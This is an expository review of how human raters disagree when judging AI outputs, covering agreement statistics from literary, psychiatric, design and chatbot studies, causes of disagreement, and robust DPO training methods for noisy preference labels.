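Readers' training seems to make a large difference in how they judge literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 readers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared human and AI imitations of well-known authors, each up to 450 words long, without knowing which were written by AI. They judged which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

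When the AI models had worked only from instructions and examples, kappa among the MFA readers was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality. Among general readers it was 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality. If each position in the pair was equally likely to win, these kappas mean that two MFA readers agreed on quality about 70% of the time, and two general readers about 54% of the time.

The researchers had expected less agreement among general readers because their tastes are more diverse. Shared training may have taught the MFA readers to notice real strengths and flaws, or given them a particular literary taste, and either would increase kappa. The MFA readers had also written the study's human excerpts, although nobody judged their own, and people who write in similar ways may look for similar things.

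*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found still higher agreement on short stories. Three professionals with experience of creative writing compared 500 pairs of stories. All three chose the same story in 70.8% of pairs, and any two of them agreed on 76.8% to 84.8%. In every pair, one story came from a small model and the other from a version of that model that the researchers had trained further to write stories. Choosing between these may be easier than choosing between stories by two accomplished writers.

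The reported Fleiss' kappa was 0.548, but the average agreement of about 80.5% would imply 0.61 for shuffled pairs. The two figures probably differ because the annotators chose the improved model about 70% of the time. If the calculation recorded votes by model, it counted some of their shared preference for that model as chance agreement.

### Mental health advice and professional work

Measured agreement was lowest among experts who rated advice on a scale. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session discussing the instructions and practising on examples, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

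The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between the raters or inconsistency. The correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores was more reliable, but the correlations still ranged only from 0.223 to 0.556.

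Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries and disclaimers was −0.203, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2. Another gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Differences in strictness can make alpha negative even if nobody ranks the responses in the opposite order, because two scores for the same response always come from different psychiatrists, while two scores drawn from the whole dataset often come from the same one and so tend to be closer. A strict and a lenient psychiatrist might still agree quite often on which of two responses is better.

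Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement, which also varied with the subject. It was largest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where scores deviated by an average of about 0.60 points, and smallest for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.46. The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the cases where a bad answer could do the most damage. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is in the profession. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

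Experts agreed more often in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, close to the rate for raters who compared short summaries in 2020. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but the result shows that relevant experience and plenty of time do not guarantee near-unanimous judgments.

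### Reading the figures side by side

The table shows the main results. A percentage cannot be ranked against a kappa or an alpha, because the statistics have different zero points and count different things as disagreement. If a choice is evenly balanced between two options, for example, the 71% agreement in GDPval is equivalent to a kappa of 0.42, close to the MFA readers' 0.41.

| Domain | Source | Raters | Items | Statistic | Disputed items removed? |
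|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Paid raters, selected partly for agreement with researchers | Pairs in the training data | 72% agreement | No |
| Chatbot answers | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened contractors | Ranked answers to varied requests | 72.6% agreement | Raters skipped very unclear requests |
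| Chatbot answers | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers against researchers | Pairs of answers | About 63% agreement | No |
| Chatbot answers (MultiPref) | Zhang and colleagues | 4 per pair | About 10,000 pairs | Weighted kappa 0.268 | No |
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | Zhang and colleagues | 3 to 5 per pair | About 12,000 pairs | Weighted kappa 0.389 | No |
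| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer3) | Wang and colleagues | 3 to 5 per pair, reduced to 3 | 40,476 pairs | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Yes, and outlying ratings too |
| App screens | Peng and colleagues | 20 designers | 600 pairs | 62.4% agreement, alpha 0.248 | No |
| Graphic design | *TASTE* | Two groups of 5 designers | 720 sets of four images | Kendall's tau 0.103 to 0.224 | No |
| Literary excerpts | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 28 MFA readers | Pairs of human and AI excerpts | Kappa 0.58 (style), 0.41 (quality) | None described |
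| Literary excerpts | Chakrabarty and colleagues | 516 general readers | Pairs of human and AI excerpts | Kappa 0.10 (style), 0.08 (quality) | None described |
| Short stories | Motwani and colleagues | 3 professionals | 500 pairs | Fleiss' kappa 0.548 | None described |
| Mental health advice | Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 responses | Intraclass correlation 0.087 to 0.295 | No |
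| Professional work | Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts in 44 occupations | Work on 220 tasks | 71% agreement | None described |

Even two kappas may not be comparable, because some measure agreement on how strongly raters preferred the winner as well as on which option won. In DesignPref, the same designers' votes give an ordinary kappa of 0.248 for the winner and 0.114 for the exact grade of preference.

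### How the choice of pairs changes the figure

How often raters agree depends partly on which pairs they compare. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's work on summaries, where the researchers judged both easy and hard pairs. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, with extra randomness in its choice of words, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from a person. An even mixture of the two kinds of pair would give 72.5% agreement, and a developer could move that average several points by changing the mixture, even if no rater changed a vote.

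The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Discussion can help people notice errors they missed, but it can also persuade them to give up their own preferences. The 95% figure therefore does not measure how often independent raters would agree if they were more careful.

Agreement on literary judgments can also vary widely with the model that wrote the text, even when the same kind of reader answers the same question. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a second set of comparisons in which the AI model had received further training on each author's books. Among the MFA readers, kappa for writing quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, while kappa for style fell from 0.58 to 0.54. Among general readers, kappa for style rose from 0.10 to 0.26, and kappa for quality barely changed.

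Jafari and colleagues found a similar effect among the psychiatrists. On boundaries and disclaimers, their scores deviated by an average of 0.92 points for responses from GPT-5 and 0.76 for the next most disputed model, Grok-4. An agreement rate measured on one model's answers may not apply to answers from later or competing models.

These examples mostly concern how easily people can tell two outputs apart. People can also appear to agree because the outputs are too alike to reveal important differences in what they want. Suppose two people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One wants an answer that draws on religious faith, and the other wants a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, both may choose the shortest, and the dataset will record them as agreeing.

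In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary chatbot answers have this problem. They surveyed 15,000 people across nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers prepared two answers that expressed opposing values and a third that balanced them. The fourth was a model's default answer.

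The main analysis used two scales from research on values around the world, one running from religious and traditional beliefs to secular reasoning and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy. Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used another model to classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and autonomous side, which contained only 41% of people's preferences. The classifier was right 80% to 91% of the time on answers with known labels, so the exact share is uncertain, but the models' answers were clearly much less varied than people's preferences.

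Preference datasets usually contain several answers to the same question, generated independently by one or more models. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, and at least one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help, because answers can express the same values in different words.

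To get more varied answers, the researchers told a single model to write four at once that represented diverse values, without naming which values to include. At least one traditional answer then appeared in 60% of sets, and at least one that emphasised security in 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In their experiments, models trained on the varied answers learned the target values far better than models trained on ordinary ones.

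The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from a separate group of 3,603 people. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinion divides on a particular request. Deliberately varied answers may well produce less agreement than near-identical ones, because they give people with different values something to disagree about. A developer who chose between datasets by agreement rate could therefore reject the one that contained more information about what people want.

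## Why raters disagree: slips, unclear tasks and differences of taste

An agreement rate shows how often raters disagree but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. Slips average out over a large panel. If every reader preferred the goldfish couplets but one in five clicked the wrong button, the majority would still almost always choose the couplets. If readers disagreed because they had imagined different audiences for the poem, the developer could state the audience and ask again. But if a fifth of readers preferred looser verse, about 200 in a panel of a thousand would vote for it, and adding readers would measure the split more precisely without reducing it.

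### What raters disputed in chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement by reading 100 pairs of answers that had divided raters from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes, and could assign more than one to a pair.

The causes of disagreement fall into four classes: unclear requests, the style of the answer, refusals and errors. The refusals class includes disputes about whether or how a chatbot should decline a request. The table shows how often the other causes appeared.

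| Cause | Class | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (verbosity) | Style | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | Style | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | Style | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified request | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| False statements or broken output | Errors | 14% | 24% |

In one dispute about length, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer took 356 words to discuss factors to consider, while the other took 53 to explain that the choice depends on personal preference. A rater who wants a quick reply and a rater who wants help deciding can reasonably choose differently.

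The coders agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical lists of causes as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error. The coding supports much of this, because in most disputes neither answer contained a mistake that one rater could have caught and another missed. But the coding had no category for misclicks or inattention, which coders can't detect from the text. A coder who sees a long answer beside a short one may name length as the cause even if the dissenting rater was only skimming. The researchers also left out disputes in which every preference was slight, where raters probably come closest to choosing at random.

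### Reasons from designers

Peng and colleagues asked the raters themselves. They invited their 20 designers back to explain their choices on 106 pairs of app screens that had split the group 11–9 or 10–10. Thirteen took part and wrote 1,378 short explanations. GPT-5 then summarised the main trade-off in each pair and grouped the summaries into four themes:

- **Density:** some designers wanted a calm screen with few options, and others wanted more information in one view.
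- **Visual style:** some trusted light, neutral colours, and others found dark or saturated ones more premium or expressive.
- **Decoration:** some valued large photos and illustrations, and others preferred a plain layout that kept attention on the task.
- **Prominence of actions:** some wanted one obvious button, and others found such screens underpowered and wanted more controls.

The designers often cared about the same things but weighted them differently. However, they saw their earlier choices before explaining them, and a designer who had chosen almost at random could still find something to praise. GPT-5 also had to describe a trade-off for every pair, even if the votes hadn't depended on one. Models trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than models trained on everyone's, which is better evidence of stable taste.

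### Do raters agree with themselves?

A more direct way to separate slips from taste is to ask the same person the same question twice. Someone with stable tastes will usually give the same answer again, while a slip is unlikely to recur. Few preference datasets include repeated questions like this.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings do not reflect a real preference. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from survey research, where it means an answer given by someone who has no opinion. They compared the scores that each rater gave on similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people scored chatbot answers on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. They used a language model to measure how close two prompts were in meaning, and collected pairs from the same rater with a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent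 if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs.

The problem is that the raters scored answers, but the measure matches scores by prompt. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) explains that each person wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and scored each one. They then scored two answers at a time from the model they had liked best. Someone who gives one answer 80 and a worse answer to the same message 40 has expressed a preference, not contradicted themselves.

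Such cases probably make up most of the pairs used to calculate the median rater's inconsistency rate of 56.4%. Across all raters, only 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. A few very consistent raters with many pairs each could explain the gap, but it is more likely that the median was calculated from different data. Ghafouri and colleagues used about 44,000 pairs to check their similarity threshold, and 54.9% of these were inconsistent, which is close to the median rater's rate. PRISM's published totals imply that people scored roughly 42,000 to 44,000 pairs of competing answers to the same opening message, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of those pairs, and the median probably comes from it.

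Even in the smaller set, similar prompts are a poor substitute for repeated questions. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In 44 of those 65, the answers also came from the same model. The researchers examined these 44 by hand and classed 25 as non-attitudes, including a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

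These cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some may not be separate judgments. PRISM showed people two answers from the same model after the opening message, so two identical answers could have appeared together.

The researchers' second dataset, PluriHarms, offers a fairer test because people rated how harmful the prompts themselves were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of the ratings differed by no more than 15 points out of 100, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters on average scored the first version 15 points higher, so many may have seen a real difference. A rater's scores can also change without changing which of two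 answers they prefer, for example if they score both 15 points higher on another day.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years for blind conversations with several models. A model trained on each person's own earlier ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's. Participants' tastes may have changed over the two years or been largely shared, or the original ratings, about 45 per person, may have been too few to learn from.

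### Estimating stable opinions

With real repeats, it is possible to estimate how much disagreement comes from people's inconsistency. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. Call f the probability that any one answer differs from the primary label. On a question with two options, a rater's two answers differ when exactly one of them departs from the primary label, so the rate of self-disagreement is

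r = 2f(1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Now let P be the share of votes for the couplets and S the share of readers whose primary label is the couplets. The votes for the couplets come from readers who prefer them and answer as usual, and from readers who prefer the looser poem but depart from their usual answer. So P = S(1 − f) + (1 − S)f, and therefore

S = (P − f) / (1 − 2f)

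If 80% of the votes go to the couplets, the repeats could lead to very different conclusions:

| Repeated judgments that readers reverse (r) | Chance that one answer is a departure (f) | Readers who stably prefer the couplets (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 18% | 10% | 87.5% |
| 32% | 20% | 100% |

All the dissent is stable in the first case and none of it is in the last. The agreement rate is 68% in all three cases, so we can tell them apart only by the repeats.

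Since few datasets repeat every question for every rater, Gordon and colleagues combine repeats from items with similar levels of disagreement. In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, they estimated that about 12% of answers departed from the rater's primary label. Correcting for this still left much disagreement. They measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. Developers had reported scores of 0.95 against combined labels. When the researchers compared predictions with each person's estimated primary label, even a classifier that always predicted each comment's majority label scored only 0.73. This way of scoring made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree.

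The method separates stable answers from unstable ones, which doesn't quite separate taste from error. A rater who misreads the instructions the same way every time still has a stable primary label. Clearer instructions could help, but they don't always work. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which giving raters a definition did little to improve agreement.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

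Stable disagreement can also come from raters' professional principles. After the three psychiatrists had rated 360 AI responses about mental health, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes about how they chose their ratings, then analysed the transcripts for explanations of the largest gaps between those ratings.

Each psychiatrist described a different priority. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and did not mark it down for missing a chance to engage more deeply. Expert B cared most about whether a response would lead someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply could make the person close the chat. Expert C emphasised cultural context and wanted responses to be open about the AI's limits.

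These priorities help explain the extreme disagreement over boundaries and disclaimers, where Expert C gave nearly every response a 2 out of 5. Expert C gave high marks only when a response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because the AI had no way to determine how isolated a user was or whom they could turn to. Expert A was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When Expert A gives a 4 and Expert C a 2, the average of 3 matches neither standard.

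Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would settle this, since the psychiatrists had already trained together on the scales. A stricter rubric could probably have made the scores agree, for example by requiring an explicit reminder. But whoever wrote that rule would be choosing Expert C's standard over Expert A's, and the two psychiatrists might still disagree about whether it was right, since, as Expert B noted, there is no objective test for a good response.

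The interviews are good evidence for the dispute over disclaimers, because Expert C's stated rule closely matches the scores. They are weaker evidence for three complete philosophies, because the psychiatrists explained their ratings afterwards and each rated every response only once, so their consistency is unknown. The paper is also inconsistent about the scales for potential harm. It treats Expert C's high scores as a sign that C saw more danger, but its description of the method makes 5 the best score on every scale. If that description is right, Expert C saw the least danger, which would not fit the paper's account of C as a uniformly demanding rater.

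### Random ratings, weak shared preferences and opposed camps

*TASTE* looks for the cause of disagreement in the pattern of votes alone. Its three tests compare five designers' rankings of four images with the rankings that five people choosing at random would produce:

- **Kendall's tau** was positive for all nine criteria, whereas random rankings would average zero.
- **Majority size** is the share of designers on the winning side of each pair. It averaged 72% to 77%, depending on the criterion. Random choices would average about 69%, not the 62.5% that *TASTE* lists, which is the probability of a 3–2 split.
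- **Majority cycles** occur when most designers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen if one designer ranks the images A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B.

The first two tests show that the designers were not all choosing at random. The third is meant to distinguish a weak shared preference from opposed camps. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21.1% of requests. According to *TASTE*, a shared order should make cycles rarer, while camps with unrelated tastes should make them more common. Between 6.2% and 15.0% of requests had cycles, and the rate was significantly below chance for four criteria. *TASTE* rules out camps and concludes that the designers shared a weak order of preference, with individual noise.

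That conclusion goes too far, because two directly opposed camps produce no cycles. Suppose four designers always rank the images A, B, C, D and the fifth always ranks them D, C, B, A. The majority's order is then consistent, every majority is 80%, and tau averages 0.2. All three tests would suggest a weak shared preference, even though the fifth designer has a stable and opposite taste. In the real data, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five criteria their group judged. That designer may have had unusual taste or rated carelessly, and repeated comparisons would help to show which. They would also help to show whether the "noise" in everyone else's rankings includes stable personal preferences.

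### Errors to remove or information to keep

Some ratings should clearly be removed. In PRISM, one rater gave an answer that merely repeated the question 47 points on one occasion and 1 point on another. But removing raters who seem inconsistent can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the less consistent half reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unstable ratings bias the data towards leniency. However, they measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, relative to that rater's usual variation. By this measure, someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones could look less consistent than someone who condemns them all.

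Deleting disputed items causes a different problem. Gordon and colleagues point out that it can raise test scores by removing the hardest cases, but a deployed system will still face those cases and users will still hold the deleted opinions.

Disagreement can also result from making people choose a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia accepted or rejected each of three answers separately, with three people judging each prompt. At least two of the three people accepted more than one answer on 79% of the 107 prompts. The researchers give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could mean 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Someone who votes for one date may still think the other is acceptable.

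People accepted 65% of all answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support, so the 79% figure doesn't show, as the researchers suggest it does, that the extra answers reflected distinct cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. But the result does show that picking a single winner can hide how many answers people would accept.

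On balance, the evidence favours keeping a dissenting vote unless something besides the dissent suggests a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found plausible reasons for most disputes, and stable differences remained in the toxicity data after correction for inconsistency. But for most preference datasets, nobody knows what share of the disagreement is stable, because the same rater rarely judges the same pair twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to measure this would add $250 to a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings.

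## Training on wrong labels: robust methods and experiments with added noise

Most research on noisy preferences assumes that each pair of outputs has a correct winner and that all disagreement comes from labels that mistakenly name the loser. The flip rate, written ε, is the probability that a label is wrong. Researchers make this assumption partly because its effects are easy to test. They can reverse a known share of the labels, train a model on the result and measure how much worse it performs.

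### How flips change a learned preference

Suppose that 80% of votes would go to the goldfish couplets if nobody slipped, and call this share p. Random slips then reverse one vote in four. As with raters who depart from their primary labels, the couplets' recorded share is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

At ε = 0.25, this comes to 65%. The couplets still lead, but their margin over an even split falls from 30 points to 15. Random flips multiply this margin by 1 − 2ε, which is positive as long as ε is below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the less preferred option leads.

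A reward model trained on enough of these votes would score the couplets 0.62 higher than the other poem, instead of 1.39 higher. The couplets would still score higher, so the smaller gap wouldn't matter to a developer who only wanted to pick the better of the two poems.

This guarantee covers only pairs that raters compared directly. Reversed labels shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so the model can misorder pairs whose ranking it has to infer. Suppose poem A should score 1 above B, B 1 above C, and D 2.2 above C, which makes D the best of the four. With a quarter of the labels reversed, a model that learned from only these three comparisons would put A 0.94 above C and D only 0.85 above C, so it would rank A first.

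Flips do more harm when their rate depends on the pair. Suppose the flip rate is 10% on three quarters of the pairs and 70% on the rest, where the worse answer sounds more confident. The average is still 25%. But in the second group, if 80% of the labels would favor the better answer without flips, only 38% do after them, and the model learns to prefer the worse answer. Because the labels share this error, collecting more of the same kind only makes the model more certain.

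### Correcting for a known flip rate

Write ℓ(w, l) for DPO's ordinary penalty, or loss, when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser, and ℓ(l, w) for the loss if the label were the other way round. Eric Mitchell proposed a conservative version in 2023 that mixes the two:

(1 − ε)ℓ(w, l) + εℓ(l, w)

With ε = 0.25, this loss is lowest on a single label when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 75%. The ordinary loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 100%, so the conservative version makes the model less confident about any one label. But it does not undo the flips: when 65% of the recorded votes favour the couplets, it trains the model to predict 57.5%, which is even further from the correct 80%.

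Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the sign of the second term and rescaled the result:

[(1 − ε)ℓ(w, l) − εℓ(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε)

This version equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. To see why, let L be the ordinary loss for the correct order and R the ordinary loss for the reverse order.

- With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the new loss is [(1 − ε)L − εR] / (1 − 2ε).
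- With probability ε the label is reversed, and the new loss is [(1 − ε)R − εL] / (1 − 2ε).

Weighting each case by its probability gives the terms −ε(1 − ε)R and +ε(1 − ε)R, which cancel. The average is therefore [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L / (1 − 2ε), which equals L because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

At ε = 0.25, the unbiased loss is 1.5 times the ordinary loss on the recorded order minus 0.5 times the loss on the reverse order. The table shows all three losses for a model that gives the correct winner a probability of 80%.

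| | Ordinary loss | Conservative loss | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct (75% of the time) | 0.22 | 0.57 | −0.47 |
| Label reversed (25% of the time) | 1.61 | 1.26 | 2.30 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Only the unbiased loss averages 0.22, the value the model would get from correct labels. But it varies twice as much from label to label as the ordinary loss, so its variance is four times as large. In general, the variance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 25 at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method needs more comparisons by roughly the same factor to match the guarantee for ordinary DPO on correct labels. Their proof uses a simplified language model and assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. In practice, they suggest tuning this rate on held-out data.

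The unbiased loss has another weakness when each pair has only one label. If the single vote is for the couplets, their recorded share is 100%, and correcting for a 25% flip rate turns that into an impossible 150%. The loss therefore keeps falling however far the model widens the gap. The errors cancel only if the model has to find patterns that hold across many pairs, because a model flexible enough to memorise each label can learn the wrong ones too.

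In their main test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to determine the correct preferences, kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the reviews' average classifier score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with the conservative loss and 0.99 with the unbiased loss, the same as ordinary DPO trained on correct labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the corresponding scores were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94.

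These large gains did not appear in a later test on chatbot answers. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the unbiased loss on two preference datasets with up to 40% of the labels reversed, and gave it the true rate of added flips. The unbiased loss did no better than ordinary DPO. With 40% of labels reversed, models trained with it beat a reference answer 79.7% of the time on Anthropic's data, against 79.6% for ordinary DPO, and 55.2% against 55.5% on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments. Sentiment is easier to learn than helpfulness, and the film-review test had no close pairs, so the errors may have cancelled more readily there. The chatbot datasets also already contained disputed labels, so the rate given to the loss was not the full flip rate.

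### Losses that do not need the flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues used a different approach, based on symmetric losses. Let z be the gap in scores in favour of the recorded winner. A loss is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K, whatever the gap. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + exp(z)), which is simply the probability that the model gives to the recorded loser. If the model gives the couplets 80%, the sigmoid loss is 0.2 when the label favours the couplets and 0.8 when it favours the other poem, and the two always add up to 1.

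Under random flips, the average loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z). Replacing ℓ(−z) with K − ℓ(z) turns this into

(1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK

The second term is the same for every model, and the first is the loss on correct labels multiplied by a positive number. The model with the lowest average loss on correct labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on the noisy labels, and the developer does not need to know ε to find it. The sigmoid loss also limits the effect of any one label. If a model is 99% sure of the correct winner and the label is reversed, the ordinary loss is 4.6 but the sigmoid loss is 0.99.

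However, a model trained with a symmetric loss learns only which answer should win, not how divided the raters were. The average sigmoid loss is lowest when the model gives the couplets a 100% probability of winning, whether 80% or 99% of votes favour them. A symmetric loss is therefore better suited to a dataset in which the minority votes are mistakes than to one in which they express a different taste.

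Nishimori and colleagues first tested the idea on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the model had to learn to rank the larger digit higher. With 40% of labels reversed, a model trained with the sigmoid loss ordered 68.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary loss. With 30% reversed, the figures were 80.9% and 66.2%.

The gains on chatbot answers were smaller. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from each dataset and used GPT-4o-mini to judge its answers against reference answers.

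| Dataset | Added flips | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 55.5% | 60.7% |

On both datasets, the sigmoid loss already had more than half of its final lead before the researchers reversed any labels. It may have been less affected by errors in the original data, or it may suit this kind of training better. Ordinary DPO lost only about five points when 40% of the labels were reversed.

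The guarantee for symmetric losses assumes that the flip rate does not depend on the content of the pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since people are more likely to mislabel two similar answers than two very different ones.

### Estimating a separate flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability P, and the estimated flip rate for that pair is ε_x, their loss is

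−log[(1 − ε_x)P + ε_x(1 − P)]

The expression in square brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label after a possible flip. When ε_x is zero, this is ordinary DPO. As ε_x rises towards one half, the label has less influence on training. When P is 50%, for instance, a label with an estimated flip rate of 25% has half the influence it would have in ordinary DPO. Above one half, the influence reverses, so a label with an estimated flip rate of 80% trains the model to prefer the answer labelled as the loser.

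ε_x is hard to estimate. A recorded share of 38% for the couplets could mean that 80% of readers prefer them and 70% of the labels are reversed, or that 38% prefer them and every label is correct. The votes on that pair are consistent with both. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that flips follow a pattern across pairs. They predict ε_x from the length of the answers, how improbable the text is under the language model, and how far apart the model rates the two answers. They then alternate between updating these predictions and updating the language model. They prove that the estimated flip rates converge, assuming that the language model already predicts the correct preferences.

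To test the method, they created a rule that calculated each label's flip probability from features of this kind and reversed the label if the probability exceeded 80%. They adjusted the rule to reverse a chosen share of all labels. The table shows how often the trained models correctly ordered unaltered test pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Model | Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Best rival method | Pair-by-pair flip rates |
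|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The improvement is much larger than for the symmetric losses, but the test suits the method unusually well. The flips followed a fixed rule based on measurable features, which is the kind of rule the method is designed to find, and human mistakes may be less regular. Although the method could use only the length features in these tests, its accuracy barely depended on how many labels were reversed, which suggests that it found and undid most of the pattern.

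With no added flips, the method's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73.1%, against 68.2% for ordinary DPO, but its answers were no better. They beat the starting model's answers 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO. Treating length as a sign of error is also risky. If many readers really want longer answers, such a method could learn to reverse their preferences.

### When error stays near zero

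Researchers have also measured how performance falls as they reverse more labels. In an early study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct preferences and judged the results. When fewer than 30% of labels were reversed, each 10-point increase in that share lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels reversed, as the trained model won more than half the time, but it did harm at 50%.

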